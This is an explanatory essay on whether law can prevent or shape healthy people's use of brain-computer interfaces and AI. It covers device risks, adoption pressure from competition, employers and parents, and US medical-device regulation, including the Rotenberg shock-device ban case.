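# Can regulation prevent or shape human enhancement through AI and brain-computer interfaces?

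## What counts as enhancement, and what can the technology do today?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or data. Some also send signals back into the brain. Researchers developed implanted BCIs for people who cannot move or speak, and patients remain their main users. Several companies now also aim to connect healthy people to artificial intelligence.

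Human enhancement means raising a healthy person's abilities above what they would otherwise be, rather than treating an illness or restoring a lost function. The term covers drugs, prosthetics and close teamwork between people and computers, as well as BCIs. In BCI-based enhancement, AI software interprets the brain's signals, and the system the user wants to reach is often an AI too.

Regulation might prevent such enhancement, or it might shape it by setting who may use the technology, for what, and with which safeguards. A law forbidding surgeons to implant BCIs in healthy people would work only if few healthy people then got one, at home or abroad. A law that allowed implants only for adults and required years of medical follow-up would accept that some people will have them. It would succeed if those people were better protected than they would have been without it. A government can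 fail to prevent enhancement and still shape it well. It can also combine the two, for instance by forbidding schools to require headsets while leaving adults free to buy them.

### From brain signal to command

The *Brain-Computer Interface Technology Assessment* by EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices, describes a BCI as a system that acquires brain signals, analyses them, translates them into commands and sends the commands to an output device.

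Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, described the hardware used by Neuralink, Musk's implant company. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain, and the threads connect to an implant in the skull. Software then interprets the activity that accompanies an intended movement and converts it into commands for a computer.

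That software, the decoder, has to learn what each pattern means. Typically the user tries to move a hand while a cursor moves on a screen, and the software records which neurons fire for which direction. In the simplest decoders the rest is a weighted sum:

cursor velocity = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the firing rate at one electrode, and each w is a weight learned from the practice session. Newer decoders replace the sum with a neural network. The weights become less accurate as the signal drifts, so systems that rely on the firing of single neurons typically need frequent recalibration, according to *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*.

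Besides mapping brain signals to movements, AI can fill gaps in a poor recording. A language model predicts what the user probably meant, much as a phone completes a half-typed word. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes future interfaces whose AI will "interpret intent" and work with limited and noisy signals. As the signal gets weaker, more of the output comes from the model's guess rather than the user's brain, and the user can't tell from a fluent sentence how much was guessed.

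Some devices also stimulate the brain. A closed-loop device reads brain activity, uses an algorithm to choose a response, stimulates the brain, and then reads its activity again. Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, reviewed uses of this method in epilepsy, depression, chronic pain and movement disorders, and described its use for cognitive enhancement in healthy people as exploratory.

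### How much each device can carry, and at what risk

Sensors closer to neurons generally pick up more detail, and getting closer generally takes surgery. The table compares the main types.

| Device | Information | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes inside the cortex | Firing of individual neurons | Open-skull surgery, bleeding, infection, scarring |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | Combined activity of nearby groups of neurons | Surgery, with infection and bleeding less often |
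| Electrodes in a blood vessel | Coarser than the best surface electrodes | Damage to or blockage of the vessel; no open-skull surgery |
| EEG headset (electrodes on the scalp) | Activity of large areas, blurred by the skull | Headache, fatigue, reddened skin |
| External stimulator (current or magnetic pulses through the scalp) | Sends signals in; reads nothing by itself | Skin irritation; rarely, seizures with magnetic pulses |
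| Ultrasound | Reads blood flow, a delayed sign of activity; focused beams can also stimulate | Little long-term evidence so far |

The longest safety record for electrodes inside the cortex comes from BrainGate, a US research programme for people with paralysis. Between 2004 and 2021 it followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days. Investigators attributed 68 adverse events to the device and classed six of them as serious, according to Tu's (2026) review of BrainGate and other implants, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*. This is about two device-related events per person per year, and one serious event for every five and a half years of use. Most of the events were skin reactions, and *Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, a review of closed-loop BCIs, lists no deaths, permanent disabilities or infections inside the skull from the device.

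A person with no other means of speaking may well accept those risks, but a healthy person would be taking them for convenience. The figures come from 14 people, and many of the skin problems arose where a connector passed through the scalp. A fully implanted device could avoid those problems, but not the risks of the operation.

Hu Dingkun (2026), summarising a US congressional commission's paper for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that many implants fail after about a year because the signal fades or parts break. Scar tissue contributes to the fading, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. A healthy user might therefore need repeated surgery to keep an advantage.

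For electrodes on the brain's surface, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives risks of 1–3% for infection, 0–4% for symptomatic bleeding, and below 1% for lasting neurological damage. These percentages are hard to compare with BrainGate's figures, which are in events per day. Tu found the same difficulty across the field, where cohorts are small and sometimes overlap, and researchers count exposure in different ways. Tu advises against treating any implant design as generally safe.

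Placing electrodes through a blood vessel is an attempt to avoid the trade-off. The company Synchron makes a stent, a small mesh tube, that carries electrodes. Doctors guide it through the veins into a large vessel beside the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and run a lead back down the neck to a receiver under the skin near the collarbone. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, compares the stent's 16 electrodes with the 96 in the array that BrainGate used. *Applications of Endovascular Brain–Computer Interface in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* ranks the stent's signal quality between that of electrodes outside the brain's tough outer membrane and that of electrodes beneath it. If healthy people ever accept implants, this kind of operation seems more likely than one that opens the skull, although it would still leave hardware in a vein of the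 brain.

Ultrasound attracts investors because it might supply more detail than EEG without surgery. *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound. Another company, Nudge, raised $100 million for a focused-ultrasound interface, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Wired for the future*. This funding reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence that either device improves anyone's abilities.

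### From treatment to augmentation

On 2 November 2026 the research institute RAND Europe and the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations released *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The report arranges the uses of BCIs along a range from treatment through restoration, assistance and optimisation to augmentation. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), a commentary on the report, the same headset can fall at different points on the range depending on its purpose, user and setting.

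Suppose a company sells an EEG headset whose software detects alertness and the intention to move a hand.

- **Treatment:** a stroke clinic links the headset to a muscle stimulator, so that each attempt to move produces a real movement and the patient relearns it.
- **Restoration:** a patient whose hand stays paralysed wears the same equipment at home, and can grip a cup again while wearing it.
- **Assistance:** a person who cannot use their hands selects letters on a screen. The hands do not recover, but the headset offers a way round them.
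- **Optimisation:** a healthy office worker uses the alertness reading to choose when to tackle hard tasks.
- **Augmentation:** a healthy technician steers a third, robotic arm while both hands are busy.

The hardware is the same in every case, so banning the headset would take it from the stroke patient as well as the technician. A rule aimed only at enhancement therefore has to regulate how people use the device.

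Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reported that a stroke patient used an implant from the German company CorTec both for therapy to recover movement and to control a computer. CorTec's chief executive called it the first documented case of one implant doing both jobs in one patient. Both uses are medical, but the case shows that an implant can gain a second function once it is in place.

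Enhancement, as defined above, begins at optimisation. Augmentation is a narrower category that means exceeding normal human capability. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations concluded that no BCI on sale had demonstrated robust augmentation in real-world conditions. This does not rule out optimisation, such as a headband that might help a tired employee concentrate, or augmentation by laboratory devices that are not on sale.

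The two organisations based their work on nine structured interviews with researchers and company staff in Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Spain. Participants at a workshop in Brussels in June then examined seven scenarios, including a neurosurgeon recovering from a stroke and a classroom of students in EEG headbands. The method suits a report meant to anticipate problems and recommend policy, but nine interviews are weak evidence for a claim about every product on the market. A trial comparing healthy users with and without each device would test that claim far better.

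Other evidence points the same way, though. Tran (2026), in *Sensory Restoration via Brain-Computer Interfaces*, reviewed 31 landmark sources, 21 of which concerned restoring a person's ability to act or communicate. Tran chose the sources by hand for a review of restoration, so the proportion does not measure the whole field. Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, treated implants for healthy people as a future possibility and focused on the questions they would raise about privacy, autonomy, inequality and the self.

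Experts consulted by RAND Europe and its partner expected the first real enhancement to be in controlling external devices. They expected speech decoding without surgery to come next, and new senses through implants later. Cognitive and emotional enhancement would need a deeper understanding of the brain. This puts cognitive enhancement, the capability that most resembles a merger of mind and machine, among those with the weakest scientific basis. The report gives no dates for any of these steps.

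### What the leading projects have shown, and what they promise

Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial of its brain implant in people with ALS, a progressive disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is the late-stage study that a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. Neuralink said that more than 30 people had taken part in its work and that the trial was the first of its kind in the United States for an implantable brain-computer interface. It did not say how many people would join the trial or how long it would last.

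The FDA has allowed Neuralink to test the implant but not to market it, as Silverman pointed out. No country had allowed a company to sell an implanted BCI until China did so in March 2026, according to NSCEB (2026), a US congressional commission on biotechnology.

Neuralink's participants have controlled computers with their brain activity, and one man with ALS typed and communicated that way. These are large gains for people with severe paralysis, but Elon Musk, the company's founder, has much larger ambitions. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, describes both Arbaugh's ability to move a cursor by thought and Musk's belief that humans and machines will become one.

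To count as enhancement, an implant would have to work better than a healthy user's own voice and hands. Tran found that implants for speech and movement now let people communicate at close to conversational speed. That is a remarkable recovery for someone who has lost the ability to speak, but a healthy person already talks at conversational speed and would gain little from such an implant.

Merge Labs, a BCI start-up, raised $252 million in a seed round that included OpenAI. OpenAI described the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Merge intends to combine biology, devices and AI in safe interfaces that carry far more information than present ones. OpenAI also expects BCIs to give "anyone" a natural way to interact with AI, which includes healthy people. Its announcement did not present a working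 device, test results or a release date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge in a personal capacity, so OpenAI's view of the company is not independent.

Some companies whose current work is medical also have aims beyond medicine. Paradromics (2026) announced a collaboration with the chipmaker NVIDIA to decode brain signals fast enough for speech restoration, with a target delay of under ten milliseconds. In the same announcement, the company described its purpose as restoring human function and advancing "human capability".

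Some predictions for headsets are bolder still. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), Bashkansky, a researcher who had just joined the start-up Conduit, imagined a morning in 2027 when a headband reads half-formed thoughts about a chart and an AI agent redraws it. Such scenes are still hypothetical, though Bashkansky called them optimistic but highly plausible. Nexithon Technologies described a defence start-up that flew three drones with EEG signals in a demonstration but published no figures for accuracy or delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether the headset outperformed an ordinary controller. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) found a significant gap between what sellers of consumer devices claim and what the products can do, and listed mind-reading among the common misconceptions.

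### Three routes by which AI can enter a person's thinking

AI can become part of how someone thinks through an implant, an external device such as a headset, or an assistant with no link to the brain. An implant provides the most detailed signal but requires surgery. Anyone can put on a headset and take it off, but the AI must work from a blurred recording of brain activity. An assistant on a phone or laptop receives only what the user types, says or shows it, and the user sees or hears its replies.

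An AI assistant fits the definition of enhancement if it lets people do what they could not have done otherwise. People have long used notebooks and calculators without calling themselves enhanced, but an assistant does more than a notebook, which only stores what its owner has worked out. It can draft an argument, compare options and recommend one, and a person who relies on it daily may hand over steps of reasoning that they once did alone.

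Bashkansky's imagined morning shows how the routes overlap. The headband saves the researcher some typing, but the AI agent does the work on the chart, so most of the gain would remain without the headband. A healthy person who wants more mental capability from AI today can therefore get much of it from an assistant alone, without surgery or a sensor.

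## Why might people adopt enhancement they would rather do without?

A person can dislike the idea of enhancement and still buy it, because refusing might leave them behind rivals who have it. In *Yes, we can! But should we?*, Fekete (2026) wrote that "a choice may be voluntary in law while becoming expensive in practice". Fekete nevertheless favours enhancement, and is chief science officer of brain.space, a company that develops ways of measuring brain activity.

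The pressure to adopt an enhancement is greatest where it brings a positional advantage, a benefit that exists only because others lack it. Suppose two colleagues compete for one promotion, and a headset helps its wearer prepare faster. If both wear one, there is still only one promotion, and both have paid for a headset. By contrast, someone who uses the headset to learn Italian benefits even if all their neighbours learn it too. Many enhancements would probably bring both kinds of benefit.

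In a collective action problem, each person's best choice leaves the whole group worse off. A small example shows how this could happen with enhancement, and how strong a ban would have to be to stop it.

### A worked example

A hundred workers share a fixed bonus pool of 1,000 in proportion to their output. Each produces one unit, so each receives 10. A new device doubles its user's output. It costs the user 4, counting both its price and what the user would pay to avoid the risk and discomfort.

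The first worker to adopt the device produces 2 of the 101 units and receives 19.8. The device costs 4, which leaves 15.8. The other 99 workers now get 9.9 each. The adopter has gained 5.8 and the others have lost 9.8 in total, and the difference is the 4 spent on the device.

If k of a worker's 99 colleagues use the device, that worker ends up with:

- 2,000/(101 + k) − 4 by adopting it
- 1,000/(100 + k) by refusing it

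| Colleagues using it | Income if you adopt | Income if you refuse | Gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.80 | 10.00 | 5.80 |
| 25 | 11.87 | 8.00 | 3.87 |
| 50 | 9.25 | 6.67 | 2.58 |
| 75 | 7.36 | 5.71 | 1.65 |
| 99 | 6.00 | 5.03 | 0.97 |

Each worker is better off adopting the device, whatever the others do. But if all hundred adopt it, each ends up with 6 instead of the original 10. A worker who then gives it up alone gets only about 5. The workers could agree not to buy one, but each would then gain 5.8 by breaking the agreement.

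The example also suggests that support for a ban would depend on how many workers have the device. With up to 42 users, each user still earns more than 10 after paying for the device, and so has a reason to oppose a ban. With 43 or more, even the users are worse off than they were at the start, but by then a ban may come too late. If the 4 is a one-off cost, such as an operation, banning the device after everyone has it saves nothing, because each worker's share is 10 with or without it. A late ban helps only if the costs recur, as with subscription fees or repeat surgery.

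### What a ban would have to do

The first adopter has the most to gain, so a penalty that deters them deters everyone. To deter them, the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, must exceed 5.8. If inspectors catch one user in ten, the fine must exceed about 58, nearly six times a worker's original income. If they catch one in a hundred, it must exceed about 580. A scan would reveal an implant, but an AI assistant on a home computer is much harder to detect.

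A weaker ban reduces use but helps the workers little. With a fine of 26 and the same one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2.6, and exactly half the workers adopt the device. Users and non-users each end up with about 6.7, which is more than 6 but well below 10. Halving the number of users therefore recovers less than a fifth of what the group lost.

An employer could also change how it divides the bonus pool. If it shared 60% equally and only 40% by output, the first adopter's bonus would rise by 3.9, which is less than the device costs. Nobody would have a reason to buy one, so nobody would have to search for hidden devices. But this would also weaken the reward for ordinary hard work, and nobody can divide the rewards of a competitive market this way.

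These figures assume that workers care only about money and treat a one-in-ten chance of losing 58 as equal to a certain loss of 5.8. Many people would fear the fine more than that, or would simply obey the law, so a real ban might work with smaller penalties, though a worker about to lose a job might ignore even a larger fine.

### When general use helps other people

So far the pool has been fixed, as the number of promotions or university places might be. If enhanced workers create new wealth, the pool grows. When everyone uses the device, each worker gets a hundredth of the pool minus 4. This exceeds 10, leaving workers better off, only if general use enlarges the pool by more than 40%, to over 1,400. If the pool grew by 60%, each worker would end up with 12, and a ban would leave the group 200 worse off.

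Whether enhancement could pass that threshold depends on the work. A salesperson who uses it to win clients from a colleague adds little to the total, while a chemist who uses it to find a new drug may add a great deal.

The chemist's patients also gain, and they are outside the pool. Suppose the hundred workers are medical researchers whose bonuses stay fixed, and the devices cost them 400 in all but make their work worth 500 more to patients. A ban would save the researchers 400 but deprive patients of 500, so it would be better to compensate the researchers. The same reasoning applies to safety, since a more alert lorry driver protects everyone else on the road.

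This is a strong reply to the case for restriction, but the benefits it depends on are still hypothetical. Seth suggested that society might become better at curing disease and limiting climate change if many people increased their mental abilities, but doubted more ambitious possibilities, such as linking brains directly. Without a proven product, nobody can estimate how much the pool would grow.

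Seth imagined people adapting their thinking to suit a brain-computer interface, perhaps because they would fall behind economically if they did not. If general use made everyone think alike, groups might get worse at solving problems.

The example also assumes that everyone can afford the device. Seth and Fekete both described a loop in which wealthy people buy enhancement first, use it to become wealthier, and then buy more. Fekete added that enhanced people might gain influence over who gets access next. Both arguments are conjecture, though competition for good schools and universities works similarly.

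### How many people want a brain implant?

The example is relevant only if many people would prefer to do without enhancement. Surveys suggest that they would, at least when it requires an implant. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* asked US adults about a chip that would let them process information faster and more accurately. The survey covered 10,260 people in November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. 78% said they would not want the chip and 20% said they would.

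Pew also asked what would happen if such chips became widespread, and 60% thought that most people would feel pressure to get one. Since 78% did not want a chip themselves, at least 38% of respondents (78% + 60% − 100%) must have held both views. People who expect pressure may not give in to it, and in 2021 hardly anyone had seen such a device. Still, a large share of the public finds the situation in the worked example plausible.

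Respondents also saw possible benefits. Some 62% thought widespread use would probably or definitely make people more productive at work, and 59% expected more innovation. But only 24% thought it would improve people's decisions, and 57% expected it to widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans.

More recent surveys give similar results for implants. Simeon (2024), in *Computer chip technology*, reported a YouGov survey across 17 markets in which 20% of respondents said they would consider having a chip in their brain, with 25% of men and 15% of women saying so.

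People are much more open to devices that need no surgery. El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 UK adults between December 2023 and March 2024 for *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*. To improve their memory or attention, 13% would consider an implant, 48% would consider a device worn outside the body, and 45% would consider neither (respondents could choose both devices). Half agreed that implanting healthy people is morally wrong, and 83% supported strict regulation. Most respondents came from an online panel and two-thirds had a degree, so they do not represent the whole country.

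That moral objection may explain some of the reluctance. In *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,142 people in Germany a description of one imaginary wearable BCI. The descriptions varied in which ability the device affected (sight, hand control or concentration) and whether it restored, maintained, improved or extended that ability. People were less willing to use a BCI for concentration than for sight or hand control, and more willing to use one that restored a lost ability. Differences in how fair and acceptable they found each use accounted for both results. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random but could not assign people's moral views, so the experiment does not prove that changing those views would change people's willingness to use a BCI.

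Average willingness to use the device was 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly in favor, although this includes the restorative uses. Together, this average and the UK figures suggest that pressure to adopt would build first around headsets and other wearables, because they are cheaper and less risky for the user and fewer people rule them out.

### Students: willingness rises when friends take part

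The best experimental evidence that other people's enhancement changes a person's own choice comes from research on drugs. Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use*, analysed answers collected in January 2011 from 2,877 students at four German universities. Each student read about a woman considering a prescription drug to help her memorise material for an exam, then rated from 0 to 9 how willing they would be to take it in her position. The researchers varied how many of her friends used such drugs, how well the drug worked, its price and its side effects.

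Willingness was 29% higher when half the woman's friends used such drugs than when none did, and 32% higher when all of them did. The difference between those two increases is too small to be meaningful. The average rating was only about 1, so a 30% increase is roughly a third of a point. Almost two-thirds of the students (65.3%) firmly refused the drug they read about.

These results support part of the worked example, since other people's use did raise willingness. But in the example, the gain from adopting shrinks from 5.80 to 0.97 as use spreads, which should make a student who considers only that gain less willing. Something else must therefore also affect willingness. The researchers suggested that common use may make a drug seem safe or morally acceptable. Students who refuse also end up worse off as others adopt, and a student who fears failing may care more about avoiding failure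 than about the size of the gain. Students with more exam anxiety were indeed more willing to take the drug, but those who rated their academic skills lower were not.

Disapproval reduced willingness. It fell by 29% when the woman's friends and acquaintances would criticise her very strongly, and students who considered such drug use immoral were much less willing to take the drug. In the example, a worker whose conscience adds the equivalent of 6 units to the device's cost would not be the first to buy it, even with no chance of being caught. Social norms may therefore hold back enhancement more cheaply than fines, as long as people believe in them. *Impact of Contextual Factors and Substance Characteristics on Perspectives toward Cognitive Enhancement* (Sattler, Forlini and colleagues, 2013) also found low willingness among students at four German universities, most of whom considered using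 such substances morally unacceptable.

In group discussions at British universities, one student said he would feel more inclined to take enhancers if he were the only one of five friends who did not. *Towards a Moral Ecology of Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement in British Universities* describes this as soft peer pressure. It also describes friends who did not take enhancers discouraging others from starting.

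All of this evidence concerns pills, and the German experiments measured what students said they would do. Peer pressure that is enough to get someone to take a pill might not be enough to get them to have surgery, because a student can stop taking a pill after the exam, but removing an implant takes another operation.

### Workers: employers already require AI

An employer's recommendation may have little effect on its own. In a survey by Franke and colleagues, cited by Sattler and colleagues, only 5.7% of respondents said they would take enhancement drugs if their employer recommended them. But some employers now require their staff to use AI.

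In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that routine use of AI was now a basic expectation. Shopify would ask about it in performance reviews, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work. In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had dismissed engineers who, without good reason, missed his deadline to start using AI coding tools. In November 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta would judge employees in 2026 partly on what they achieved with AI.

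Employees at these companies may get a worse review or lose their job if they refuse, so they cannot decide only on whether the assistant is worth using. The pressure comes from management, whereas in the worked example it comes from colleagues. The three companies show that employers will make an assistant compulsory when they think it raises output, but not how common such rules are, since all three are technology companies whose leaders have strong views about AI. Employees may object far more to a device that requires surgery or records their brain activity.

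Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, considered an employer who orders staff to wear EEG headsets that monitor their attention and help them focus. They found it hard to see why this must be wrong in itself, since employers already send staff on compulsory training courses and few people object. But they accepted that a headset might threaten workers' privacy, make them feel watched, or interfere with their freedom to let their minds wander, which may help them think creatively.

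The comparison with training also depends on whether the headset works. Workers could lose a bonus if a headset misreads their attention, which is worse than wasting an afternoon on a useless course. Erler and Müller noted that researchers have questioned the accuracy of such headsets, and that some people do better work while distracted than their colleagues do while concentrating. Workers might also focus harder just because they know their employer is monitoring them, in which case a fake headset would have the same effect. Erler and Müller thought pressure to accept implants was less relevant to civilian work, at least for the foreseeable future.

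### Firms and investors: money without much sign of rivalry

Firms compete too, and a firm that buys devices for its staff may ignore the health risks to them. Suppose a hundred firms share a market of 1,000, and an implant costs 2 to buy but carries health risks worth 10. Even the first adopter could gain only 9.8 in sales, so a self-employed person, who would bear the full cost of 12, would refuse it. A firm that counts only the purchase price of 2 would buy it and leave its employees to bear the health risks. This would not happen if employees could demand higher pay for the risk or refuse the implant without losing their jobs.

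Pressure to adopt BCIs remains conjecture, since the mandates at Shopify, Coinbase and Meta concern ordinary AI tools. A chief executive who requires AI use may fear competitors, but may also simply believe that AI saves money.

Investors have put money into BCI companies such as Merge Labs, but the size of an investment does not show why they made it. They may fear losing a market to rivals, or they may just expect healthy people to buy the product.

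The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 500 US consumers and found that 39% were interested in non-invasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026). As a technology investor, the firm stands to benefit from finding demand. Interest in a headband that improves sleep also doesn't show that people would buy one to keep up with colleagues.

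### Parents: a choice whose risks fall on someone else

Parents who worry about their child's prospects may feel more pressure on the child's behalf than on their own. The closest evidence is about embryo screening. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reported a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When asked in general terms, people favoured screening for disease over screening for traits such as intelligence. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

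People may therefore accept more enhancement when they face a particular choice than when a pollster asks them about the principle. If the same is true of BCIs, surveys such as Pew's underestimate future demand. However, choosing between embryos doesn't involve operating on a child, and avoiding a risk of low IQ differs from seeking an advantage. The study also doesn't show whether people would choose differently if other families were already screening.

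Schools have gone further than parents in using brain devices on healthy children. Erler and Müller write that by 2019 some schools in China had tried an EEG headband from BrainCo that reports pupils' attention levels to their teachers. They say the trials caused controversy and that others have questioned the company's claims about training attention. In the UK survey by El-Osta and colleagues, 48% of respondents agreed that under-18s should not have access to BCIs and 19% disagreed.

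Fekete imagined parents going much further and making a child fiercely competitive, or unusually obedient. Either trait might help in some circumstances, but the child could not judge the change beforehand, and might approve of it later only because it had changed them. Fekete argued that if an enhancement ever became safe, reliable and widely available, parents might have a duty to provide it, as they now have a duty to educate their children. The evidence is far from supporting such a duty, because nobody has followed children for long enough after brain stimulation to know how it affects their development.

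In the worked example, an adult who adopts a device bears the full cost of 4, including the health risks. A parent who adopts one for a child pays for the device, but the child bears the health risks. A parent who underestimates those risks will adopt sooner than an adult choosing for themselves, and each family that does so gives other families more reason to adopt.

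## Can medical device law keep brain implants from healthy people?

Competition among workers, students and parents can spread an implant only once companies are allowed to sell it and surgeons are allowed to fit it. In the United States, the European Union and China, the maker of a high-risk medical device needs permission before the first sale. Regulators can therefore withhold permission instead of having to search for users or persuade people to give up a device they already have.

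However, legislators wrote these rules to protect patients, and a healthy person who wants an implant is not a patient in the usual sense. Whether the rules apply to that person depends first on how they define a device.

### Why a US device needs no medical purpose

US law defines a device as an instrument or implant intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The definition also includes products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", as quoted in FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *General Wellness* (2026). An implant sold to sharpen healthy people's memory would therefore be a device, even if the company never mentioned an illness.

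A company whose implant only records brain activity might argue that the device does not affect the brain's functions, but this argument looks weak because the company would be selling surgery that gives the user a new way to act. The argument would be stronger for an EEG headset sold as a game controller, which changes nothing in the body.

Both branches depend on intended use, the purpose a maker claims for its product. The FDA can also consider the product's design and how the maker distributes it. The FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) set out which evidence is relevant. Under these rules, a product does not acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that doctors use it for something else.

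### From the first trial to approval

Before researchers can test an unapproved brain implant in people, the FDA must grant an exemption and an ethics committee must approve the trial. The FDA can refuse if the risks to volunteers outweigh the expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge to be gained. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects.

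A healthy volunteer has far less to gain from brain surgery than a patient who cannot speak. But the FDA also counts the value of the knowledge a trial would produce, and healthy people regularly join early drug trials that cannot benefit them. The agency could therefore allow an enhancement trial, especially one that avoids opening the skull.

The company then needs FDA approval to sell the implant. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sirbu, Morley and colleagues, 2025) places implanted BCIs in Class III, the highest. The maker of a Class III device must provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective for the use on its label. To judge this, the FDA weighs the probable "benefit to health" against the probable risk of injury or illness.

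It is debatable whether remembering more names or controlling a third arm is a benefit to health. But the FDA has already approved implants for people with no disease. In 2006 it approved silicone breast implants for cosmetic enlargement in women aged 22 and over, and required the makers to follow tens of thousands of women for ten years. An enhancement implant could win approval on similar terms. The age limit and the follow-up also show how device law can shape an enhancement it allows.

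Sirbu and colleagues consider the present rules inadequate for the next generation of BCIs. They matched the duties that makers owe to users with the rules that enforce them. For the duty to provide therapeutic benefit, they cited the FDA's approval process, but for the duty to protect a person's continuing identity, they listed only general human rights standards. Reviewers have long experience of judging infection and bleeding, but much less basis for judging whether an implant that adjusts mood might change its user's character.

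### What doctors may do with an approved implant

Once the FDA lets a company sell a device for one purpose, doctors may use it for others. This is called off-label use, and Congress protected it for devices in 1997. A surgeon could therefore offer a healthy client an implant approved for paralysis, even if the company never sought approval for enhancement.

This opening does not yet exist in the United States for implants that let people control computers. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment for Congress, found that BCIs for people with severe disabilities were not yet on the market. Neuralink's pivotal trial is a step towards bringing one to market. The opening already exists for implants that stimulate the brain. *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, mentions NeuroPace's epilepsy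 implant, which has had FDA permission since 2013, and describes deep brain stimulation to enhance healthy people as largely experimental.

The 1997 provision protects doctors who treat a patient for "any condition or disease". The FDA could argue that a healthy person has neither, so the protection does not apply. Even if a court agreed, the operation would not automatically become illegal, because the FDA mostly regulates those who make and sell devices, while the states license doctors and regulate their work. A state legislature or medical board could forbid surgeons to put implants in healthy people, but other states might not follow.

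For now, liability probably deters surgeons more than device law does. A surgeon who injured a healthy person's brain would have to justify the risk to a court, and few hospitals would want to host the operation. That deterrent will weaken if medical use makes the operation safer and more familiar.

### A test case: banning one use of a shock device

If surgeons started implanting healthy people, the FDA might want to ban that use while keeping the device available to patients. It has tried to ban a single use of a device once before, in a case unrelated to enhancement.

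The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe mental disabilities. Some of them hit or bite themselves badly enough to cause brain injury or blindness. Staff used a device that gave the wearer an electric shock to discourage such behaviour. The FDA proposed a ban in 2016 and issued it in *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020). It had found risks including burns, panic and post-traumatic stress, and only weak evidence of lasting benefit.

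The ban did not cover other uses, such as shocks to help people stop smoking. Smokers usually control the device and can switch it off, which many of the Center's patients could not do. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's case summary, *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the FDA had never before tried to ban one use of a device while allowing others, and no one had previously challenged a device ban in court.

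The Center and its patients' families sued, and in July 2021 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, struck down the ban by two votes to one. In *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), the majority relied on the off-label provision, which forbids the FDA to interfere with a doctor's use of any "legally marketed device". Companies could still sell shock devices to smokers, so the devices remained legally marketed. Banning only one use would limit what doctors could do with them, which Congress had forbidden. The FDA could have banned the devices for every purpose or refused to approve them in the first place.

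Chief Judge Srinivasan dissented, asking why Congress would make the FDA choose between losing a highly beneficial use and tolerating a highly risky one. The agency already regulates some devices differently depending on their purpose. For instance, it puts certain electrical stimulators in a higher risk class when they are meant to treat depression than when they are meant to treat insomnia. Srinivasan thought the FDA could reasonably conclude that a device might be legally marketed for one purpose but not another.

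Under the majority's reading, the FDA could have stopped doctors from giving an approved implant to healthy people only by denying it to paralysed patients too. Disability Scoop's *Court Won't Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021) reported that the full court declined to rehear the case.

Congress then changed the law in December 2022. The amended section, the U.S. Code's *Banned devices*, lets the FDA ban one or more intended uses of a device, which makes it illegal to market the device for those uses. FDA Law Blog's *Doctoring the Law* (2022) criticised the change as a step towards letting the FDA regulate medicine. The law firm behind the blog had represented the Center.

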